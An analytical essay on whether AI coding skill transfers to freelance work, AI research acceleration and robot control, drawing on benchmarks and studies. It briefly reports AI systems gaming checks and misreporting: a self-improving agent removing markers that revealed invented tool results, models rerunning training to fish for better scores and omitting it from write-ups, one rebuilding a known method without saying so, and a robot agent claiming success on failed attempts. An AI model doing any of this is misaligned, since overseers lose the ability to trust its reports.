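If models improved only where a program can check the answer, the improvement would be clearest in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm every step. Models have made great progress there. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it rewrote a known, famously long and difficult proof in a language that a proof checker can read.

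Human evaluators score AI agents on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in all, or $600 each on average. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. An agent does each project, and the evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

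When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Some of that increase came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

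The best score on the freelance projects, which people judge by eye, rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. This is evidence against the prediction that progress will stop where automatic checking does. But the gains came later than those on coding benchmarks. In October 2025, agents failed nearly all the freelance projects, while models already solved most of SWE-bench Verified.

However, a change only has to pass the tests on SWE-bench, whereas a freelance project has to match a professional's work. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% with partial credit on FrontierCode 2.0, which applies maintainers' standards to software. That is not far above its score on freelance projects, although the scales are different. Much of coding's apparent lead may therefore come from easier marking.

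Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives other results from the same launch, which make it possible to compare leading models in coding and in other work:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (mergeable code) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | – | 65.5% | 61.2% |
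| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | about 21% | about 21% | – |
| Business automation | 51.4% | – | – | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work), head-to-head rating | 1,785 | 1,800 | – | – |

Fable is the best coder of the four, and Fable or its sister model Mythos leads on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison. But Anthropic chose the tests, and several have no score for Carbon, Google's newest model. Carbon was also run on the FrontierCode tasks at medium effort, a lower setting than Fable's.

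Coding scores predict the other results only loosely. Fable is less than 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode but completes about twice as many freelance projects. The scoring may explain part of this difference. A project counts only if it meets a professional's standard, so a small improvement across many projects can bring a lot of them up to that standard at once. Carbon beats Fable on business automation despite being 8 points behind on FrontierCode.

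AA-Briefcase scores models on whether their work meets written requirements and on how it fares in side-by-side comparisons. Fable meets the requirements, which are easier to check, more often, while Opus does slightly better in the comparisons. Opus's 15-point lead is tiny, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons if the ratings work as they do in chess. Still, Opus, the slightly weaker coder, is at least as good as Fable at producing office work that judges prefer.

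None of these successes shows that coding skill transferred to other work. Amodei expected models to generalise from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, and rising scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects fit that expectation. But scores would also rise if a lab commissioned thousands of similar projects, had professionals write rubrics for them, and trained its models on the results.

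Freelance projects are also among the easier kinds of work to judge, because the client writes a brief and an evaluator can compare the delivered files with a finished example. A plan for a mission to Mars, Amodei's example, would take years to judge, and there would be no professional's version to compare it with.

### Laguna's strengths and weaknesses

Models from coding-first labs should be a better test. If coding is an especially good route to general intelligence, these models should be better at other tasks than their size and budget would suggest.

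Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026, less than nine weeks after starting to train it. It has 118 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max has 1.6 trillion, nearly 14 times as many, and uses 49 billion for each token. Poolside compared the two with several other models. Five of the models in the comparison, including these two, have scores on both coding and Toolathlon, a test of using software tools:

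| Model | Parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Undisclosed | 80.0 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| Laguna S 2.1 (Poolside) | 118 billion | 70.2 | 40.4 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max | 1.6 trillion | 64.0 | 9.0 | 55.9 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 975 billion | 63.8 | – | 45.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 billion | 56.4 | – | 34.3 |

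Laguna beats DeepSeek's model by more than 31 points on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, but trails it by 6 points on tool use. Its advantage seems limited to coding. The comparison with Meta's general-purpose Muse Spark suggests the same. Laguna scores slightly higher on SWE Atlas, which tests answering questions about codebases (46.2 against 42.2), but nearly 26 points lower on Toolathlon.

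Poolside could argue that coming within 6 points of a much larger model is a good result for a small one, and that Laguna also beats Inkling and Nemotron on tool use, although both are several times its size. The five models rank in the same order on Toolathlon as on Terminal-Bench, except that Laguna and DeepSeek swap places. A straight line fitted to the other four models predicts a Toolathlon score of about 60 for Laguna, 10 points more than it got. The same line misses DeepSeek's score by nearly 7 points, so Laguna's shortfall is only weak evidence that its tool use lags behind its coding.

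Some of the figures need caution. Poolside ran Laguna with its own software, and for every model it took the highest score reported by the model's maker or a public leaderboard. DeepSWE is also an unusually hard test. Poolside's smaller Laguna XS 2.1, with 33 billion parameters, scored 33.4 on Terminal-Bench but only 0.3 on DeepSWE, so on long tasks, specialising in code evidently doesn't make up for a model's small size.

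The larger difficulty is that tool use is closely related to coding. Besides Toolathlon, Poolside's full comparison covers five tests of programming and command-line work, but none of medicine, law, teaching or writing. Results in those fields would be a much better test of Warner and Kant's belief that a machine that masters software will have acquired most of human intelligence. Poolside instead promoted Laguna as the best coding agent of its size and as suited to running on a customer's own machine.

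### Reflection's path from coding to Beam

Reflection AI has moved further from its original plan, which was to build an autonomous coding system first. It released its first model, Beam, in October 2026 and presented it from the start as a model for coding, reasoning and agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* that Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in under four weeks, then ran RL for another four weeks.

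The RL involved more than 100 million attempts at tasks and ran on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Reflection also penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou, the company's co-founder, told Marshall that if a team applies such a penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. He said that with enough RL, the model learns to solve tasks using few tokens.

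Reflection reports that Beam got better at browsing the web during training, although none of its training tasks involved browsing. When it had web access, it also learned by itself to question other AI models and to read documents with text-recognition software. A coding-first lab would hope to see this kind of transfer, and it fits Surge AI's finding that practice at long tasks teaches habits that are useful elsewhere.

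However, browsing is fairly near transfer from coding, because an agent that can search a software project, follow references between files and work out which result matters can do much the same with web pages. The training also covered more than code, so the improvement may have come from other tasks. To find out, Reflection would have to train a second copy without the coding tasks and see whether it learned to browse just as well.

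Reflection's early focus on coding did not give it a lead in coding. Reflection reports that its model Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 88.3. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Beam scores 30 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tenth among models whose weights anyone can download. Franzen gives 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon on the same index. Reflection emphasises that Beam is cheaper to run than many of its rivals. It says Beam matches the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computation, though it calls the comparison approximate.

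Reflection's commercial case has changed along with its model. It now offers Western customers an open alternative to Chinese models, at a low cost per finished task. Its founders may still believe that coding leads to general intelligence. FutureSearch estimates that the company spends about $150 million a month renting computing power, and a lab spending that much needs customers well before it reaches superintelligence. But a company that believed coding alone would soon lead to all other abilities would have less reason to build a general-purpose model so early.

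A broad comparison of benchmarks would neither support nor refute Magic's plan, which only needs a model that can do every job at Magic.

Neither Laguna nor Beam is a pure test of whether coding leads to general intelligence. Poolside's models are first trained on general text, and Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, a dataset so large that it almost certainly includes a lot of ordinary writing.

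Outsiders may be able to test for transfer better with Beam than with most models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection released both the weights and the recipes for the later stages of training. If the recipes are complete enough, another lab could use them to train a smaller model with and without the coding tasks, which would directly test whether training on coding improves other abilities.

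## Whether coding skill speeds up AI research

Coding skill could lead to general intelligence even if it never carried over to law or medicine. A model that programs well enough might speed up AI research, and that research might produce the abilities the model lacks, from learning on the job to controlling a robot. Magic's plan depends on this, but the best evidence comes from much larger labs, which have enough chips to try it.

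### One turn of the loop

Suppose researchers notice that during RL their model spends most of its attempts on tasks it can already do. One of them suggests giving harder tasks more weight. The team decides what result would count as an improvement, and someone changes the training code. They train the new version for two days on a few hundred chips, alongside an unchanged one. The team compares the two models, then drops the idea, alters it or tries it at a larger scale. If the change keeps working, the lab uses it to train its next model, which helps with the next idea.

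Every step can go wrong. The idea may be weak, or someone may have published it years ago. The experiment may be too small to give a clear result, or it may have to wait a week for chips. The code may contain a mistake that no test catches, because a faulty training program often finishes without an error message and produces a slightly worse model. The difference between the two models may be due to chance, or it may vanish at a larger scale, as the benefit of better-selected web text did on some tests of Google's trial models. And the next model may score higher on the lab's benchmarks without being a better researcher, which would stop the loop.

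Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in a frontier lab's research, in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Writing code is a small part of the list, though it may take up much of a researcher's day. The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that a model able to pass the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

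By May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was arguing in his newsletter, Import AI, that models could do the engineering half of AI research. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), models write the code and increasingly write the tests and check the code too, which speeds up everyone who works on AI. The size of the speedup depends on the other steps in the research process.

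### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Imagine a research project that takes 100 hours: 40 of coding, 30 of choosing experiments and interpreting results, and 30 of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the 40 hours become 4 and the project takes 64. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

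By Amdahl's law, making 40% of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use this law in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* to argue that even a hundredfold speedup of some parts of AI research may speed up the whole only slightly.

| What AI speeds up | Coding (hours) | Choosing and interpreting | Waiting for experiments | Total | Speedup |
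|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding, tenfold | 4 | 30 | 30 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Coding, a hundredfold | 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Coding and choosing, tenfold | 4 | 3 | 30 | 37 | 2.7 |
| The same, with experiments that take half as long | 4 | 3 | 15 | 22 | 4.5 |

Once coding is ten times faster, making it a hundred times faster speeds up AI research very little. Choosing and interpreting experiments faster helps much more, but waiting for experiments to run then takes up about 80% of the remaining time. To go faster still, a lab needs more chips or experiments that use less compute.

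The table also assumes that AI chooses experiments as well as people do. If its choices were half as likely to succeed, the lab would need two 37-hour projects for each success, or 74 hours, compared with 64 hours if people chose the experiments and AI only wrote the code. A lab whose AI chooses poorly may do better to let its staff choose.

These shares of time are invented, and Amdahl's law is probably too strict for research. It treats the steps as a queue, but a lab can run many experiments at once, and when code is cheap, researchers can work differently. They might write extra checks before an expensive run, or try an idea in twenty small versions first. Economists often use a formula that allows for this kind of substitution. The version that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

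$$\text{software progress}\ \propto\ L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. With C fixed, ten times the labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives about 12.6 times. Returns diminish, but progress has no ceiling. It's hard to believe the formula holds at the extremes, since thought can't replace experiments entirely. For moderate speedups, it may well be more accurate than the table.

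Either way, computing power matters a great deal. By this formula, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips for experiments needs about 6.6 times the research labour to keep up. This puts a small coding-first lab at a disadvantage unless its models are much better at research than everyone else's.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The loop already works on a small scale where a program can score the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of the training time, which limited the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

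At Google, 0.7% of computing capacity amounts to a great many machines. But these are savings on work Google was already doing. AlphaEvolve made training a Gemini model slightly cheaper, but it didn't make the model more intelligent. A lab also can't keep finding such savings in the same code indefinitely.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to a system that improves itself. It begins with a simple coding agent, which edits its own program to make a new version. Each new version attempts a set of software tasks. The system archives the versions that still work and can build later ones from them. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

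This is a large improvement, but only in the scaffolding around the model. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, for example, and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The underlying language model did not change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process also stayed unchanged, so the system did not improve the process by which it improves itself. When Zhang and colleagues asked one version to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run, it cheated by removing the markers that revealed the inventions.

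The experiment relied on coding skill being a good proxy for skill at self-improvement. That is reasonable for improving a coding agent, but less so when the next step is a new training method, where there may be no ready-made way to score ideas.

### Agents with a whole research question

Kirgis and colleagues studied how agents manage without such a score, using unpublished papers that two research teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments and web access. The agent could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

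The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark for any single quality was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality. The agents had suggested research directions much like those of the original authors, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found no effect, and gave up on them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

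The agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credit unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and none recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Doctoral students do this too, but they usually have a supervisor who tells them to rerun the experiment.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, both of Princeton, acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in this debate. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. A conference paper is also a stricter test in some ways than a lab needs, because a lab would be happy with a badly written note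 if it contained one trick that made training 5% cheaper.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test for Epoch AI that is closer to what labs want. Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a training method that would match SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

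On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and it achieved 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after equal amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Because training involves chance, this raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. In the 100-hour project, a lab that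 uses these agents has to add hours for checking their work.

Newer models whose training data covered SDPO did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

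That appears to contradict Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had no trouble with the engineering. I suspect the word covers two different skills.

AI research involves both getting a program to run, which gives clear feedback at every step, and getting a training method to work, where a mistake shows up only as a slightly lower score. Practice on ordinary software tests mostly teaches the first skill.

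### Whether developers work faster

These experiments tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as a helper. METR ran a randomised trial of AI assistance in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

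By February 2026, METR had newer data in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time. Either difference could be due to chance. METR thought the true benefit was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks where it would help most out of the study. In the 100-hour project, an 18% saving on coding would cut the total to about 93 hours.

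The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial's lasting lesson is that self-reports of speedup are unreliable. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, it found that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate their own speedup. Figures for how much AI a lab uses are also weak evidence of faster research, because they don't show what the researchers discovered. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI data showing that coding agent use among the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during one summer.

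### Two labs, two answers

In October 2026 Google published a safety and security report on Google DeepMind's new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab saw no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

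A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In the article, the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much looser meaning than AI that improves itself without human help.

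Both statements can be true. Good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so a lab may need more help every year to keep its old pace. A steady index therefore doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, though it is evidence against the idea that AI-written code brings rapid acceleration on its own.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team spent 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and reached a different result. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds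 that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop works, but it has large gaps. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word that it saw no bottlenecks.

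*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the lab's methods use that power. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capability. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if labour and chips matter equally, three times the progress in methods takes 3², or nine, times the labour.

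Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed.

Tadepalli objects that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Under the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, tripling software progress would take a more than sevenfold rise in labour alone, or a threefold rise in both labour and chips. On this view, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half. The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so it depends on how many chips the company actually moved to research. AI would also still deserve some indirect credit, since better AI was the reason for buying the chips.

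It is unclear why the two labs differ. Anthropic's agents may be better at this work, or its staff may rely on them more. The labs also use different indexes, and METR had access to unreleased models that may have made a recent acceleration easier to see. Anthropic has focused on coding agents for longer than most of its rivals, so its lead here, if real, is what believers in the coding route would predict. But this is one case, and Anthropic trains general-purpose models with far more computing power than any coding-first lab has.

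### Patel and Erdil

METR's findings changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect that, unless labs deliberately slow down, some company in 2027 would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

Patel published a forecast on 13 November, after changing his views over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

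Patel's main reason is the progress of models in mathematics. They struggled with school competitions in 2024 but have since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions, in 88 hours. They did this without much ability to ask new questions or found new fields. Patel thinks that limitation matters less in AI research, because a lab is content with a recipe that works even if nobody knows why, while mathematicians want understanding and often treat a proof as only a means to it.

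He also thinks many advances in AI come from combining existing ideas with great persistence. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. After talking to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, he believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already found its central mechanism useful.

It is easy to say in hindsight that an advance followed from earlier ideas. Epoch tested models on much the same task, reaching a recent advance from the ideas that came before it, and they failed. But they had only 3,000 GPU-hours each, and a lab could afford thousands of such attempts. The comparison with mathematics has another weakness. A failed proof uses only the computing time the model took to write it, whereas a failed training method also uses a training run, and a method that works at small scale may have to be tested again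 at full scale. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that show up in small, quick experiments.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave longer estimates on 27 November in a conversation with Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

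Erdil accepts that AI can help with research, but he doubts that this help can compound for long when a lab has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In the strong version of this feedback loop, better AI uses the same chips more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the process continues through many powers of ten. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect that.

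A short calculation shows what they would need to measure. Let A be the efficiency of a lab's software, and suppose AI does all the research, so that labour grows in proportion to A while the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that the same effort yields less progress by a factor of A^(−β). With the exponent of 0.55 for labour, the growth rate of A is then proportional to

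$$A^{0.55}\times A^{-\beta}=A^{\,0.55-\beta}$$

If β is 0.3, software that is ten times as efficient improves about 1.8 times as fast, so the loop accelerates. If β is 0.8, it improves only about 0.56 times as fast, so the loop slows down even though AI does all the work. Anthropic may have doubled the pace for one year, but that would be consistent with either value of β, especially if the company was also adding chips.

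Even if AI research accelerates in a loop, it has to improve the right abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits them at ordinary work. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove such weaknesses quickly. They may, but they would first need a way to tell whether a new method helped. A lab can measure training speed in an afternoon, but it might have to wait months after each change to find out whether a model learns a job over that time, as Patel's video editors do.

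## Robots and the physical world

A model that could do all the work done on a computer might still be no use at plumbing or nursing, and practice at coding may do little to prepare it for such work. In some physical tasks, a small error in position or force can ruin an attempt. For example, a robot can't fit a plug into a socket if its hand is one centimetre off. A robot also has to work from what its cameras and other sensors pick up, and it sometimes has to act before a model could finish reasoning, such as when a cup is falling. People have never written down much of what they know about handling objects, such as how firmly to hold an egg. Some models trained with more code scored slightly lower on tests of physical common sense, probably because the code replaced everyday writing in their training data.

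Practice is also slow. If a robot takes two minutes to load a dishwasher and a person takes one minute to put everything back for the next attempt, a million attempts would keep one robot busy for 5.7 years. At this rate, the 100 million attempts in the RL for Reflection AI's Beam would take about 570 years. A robot may also break plates during practice, and these can't be restored from a copy as a deleted file can.

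### Moravec's paradox and LeCun's world models

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels easy because people don't notice much of the work involved. If Moravec is right, progress at coding is a poor guide to progress at physical tasks such as housework.

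Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, goes further and argues that models trained mainly on text will not reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of how the world behaves. He wants machines to learn a world model from video and other sensory data. A world model predicts what will happen if a possible action is taken in the present situation, and a planner can then choose the action with the best predicted result. The prediction should be abstract. If a glass is pushed off a table, it is useful to predict that the glass will break but pointless to predict where each splinter will land.

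LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. Laguna M.1's 30 trillion training tokens, at three or four bytes each, come to about the same amount, although a person could not read that much text in a thousand lifetimes.

Counting raw bytes overstates how much the child learns, because one second of looking at a room is much like the next. In addition, people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun's argument is therefore more convincing about physical skill than about intelligence in general.

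### Programs that control a robot

Code could reach the physical world most directly if a model wrote the program that controls the robot. In 2022, Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google introduced this approach as Code as Policies. (In robotics, a policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the robot senses.) Asked to put the red cup on the top shelf, a model might write:

```python
cup = find("red cup")
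if cup is None:
    report("No red cup in view")
else:
    grasp(cup)
    move_above("top shelf", height=0.10)
    lower_until_contact()
    release()
```

This program contains a plan but almost no physical skill. The `find` function has to recognise the cup in a camera image and work out its position, and `grasp` has to calculate where the fingers go. Engineers wrote such functions in advance, and with them quite old models can often complete simple tasks. *RoboInspector* (2025) reports average success rates of 65% to 85% for eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on grasping, moving and rotating objects.

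*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the success came from the engineers. The researchers tested 12 models on seven tasks and found that success fell as they gradually replaced the ready-made functions with more basic ones, such as a tool that calculates joint angles. With only basic functions and one attempt at each program, no model matched the robotics programmers among the researchers, whose own programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, though the programmers had been able to test and correct their work first. When the researchers let models revise their programs, gave them text descriptions of what had changed in the scene and combined several candidate programs, the resulting agent matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

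Fu and colleagues also used RL on a small coding model, with rewards from a physics simulator instead of software tests. On a real robot arm, the model's success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking cubes, over 25 trials of each task. So a model can learn some physical tasks from verifiable rewards, at least when its program can call the same perception and movement tools in the simulator and in the laboratory.

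Newer models need less help. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) gave agents colour images and a motion planner, but no object positions, depth sensor or ready-made grasps. Success rates on 25 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. The weaker agents often never reached the right place, while the stronger ones more often reached it but then failed to grip the object, dropped it or put it down badly. Agents also misjudged the outcome. In one of its two set-ups, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts. In ordinary coding, an error message or a failed test would usually reveal the failure, but here the agents had to judge from the images and the robot's feedback.

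Finding the right object also remains a problem. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 51.4% of tasks, the best result, but acted on the wrong object in 23.5% of attempts.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that models' success varied widely across ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each task, then faced ten new scenes per task with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No attempt at the laundry, where clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them, ended with even one item in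 the washing machine.

### Full information and second chances

Unlike a coding agent, a robot usually lacks full information and can't start again. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference that makes. It tested eight agents on 456 of the harder tasks from a collection of 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots. In the "privileged" setting, an agent can read the exact state of the simulator and start again as often as it likes before submitting its solution. In the "standard" setting, it has only the robot's sensors and usually can't start again.

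On the 391 tasks that have both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% in the privileged setting and 30% in the standard one. The researchers then ran it again in the standard setting, restoring one advantage at a time:

| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only, usually no restarts | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
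| Sensors, exact state and unlimited restarts | 68% |

Restarts helped more than exact information, especially with precise work. Agents that reached an assembly step failed it 34% of the time in the privileged setting and 80% in the standard one. The gap was smaller for placing an object, where the failure rates were 23% and 35%. In one attempt in the standard setting, Claude Opus 5.5 had to mount the guard on a fan and held it more than 36 degrees out of line, when the task allowed 5. A few failed attempts might show an agent how the guard moves when pushed, which it can't learn from the guard's exact position alone.

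These figures understate what agents can do across all the tasks, since the researchers left out most of the easier ones. Each agent also had only one attempt per test. Even so, the figures are the best evidence that planning skill learned in a codebase depends partly on conditions that a kitchen lacks.

In 61% of a sample of standard attempts, the agents mostly controlled the robot directly rather than through a program. They sent a short series of movements, looked at the new images or sensor readings, and chose the next movements. This worked because the simulated world paused while they reasoned. When it kept running, 97% of attempts relied on programs, since a program can react far faster than a language model. On the 54 tasks tested both ways, Astra solved 23 with the pauses and 17 without them, while Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4.

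### Coding scores and robot scores

If coding skill produced robot skill, models that code better should also control robots better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 language models and finds a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding benchmarks and an index of robot control. Much of this correlation may reflect how capable the models are overall, as with other pairs of abilities.

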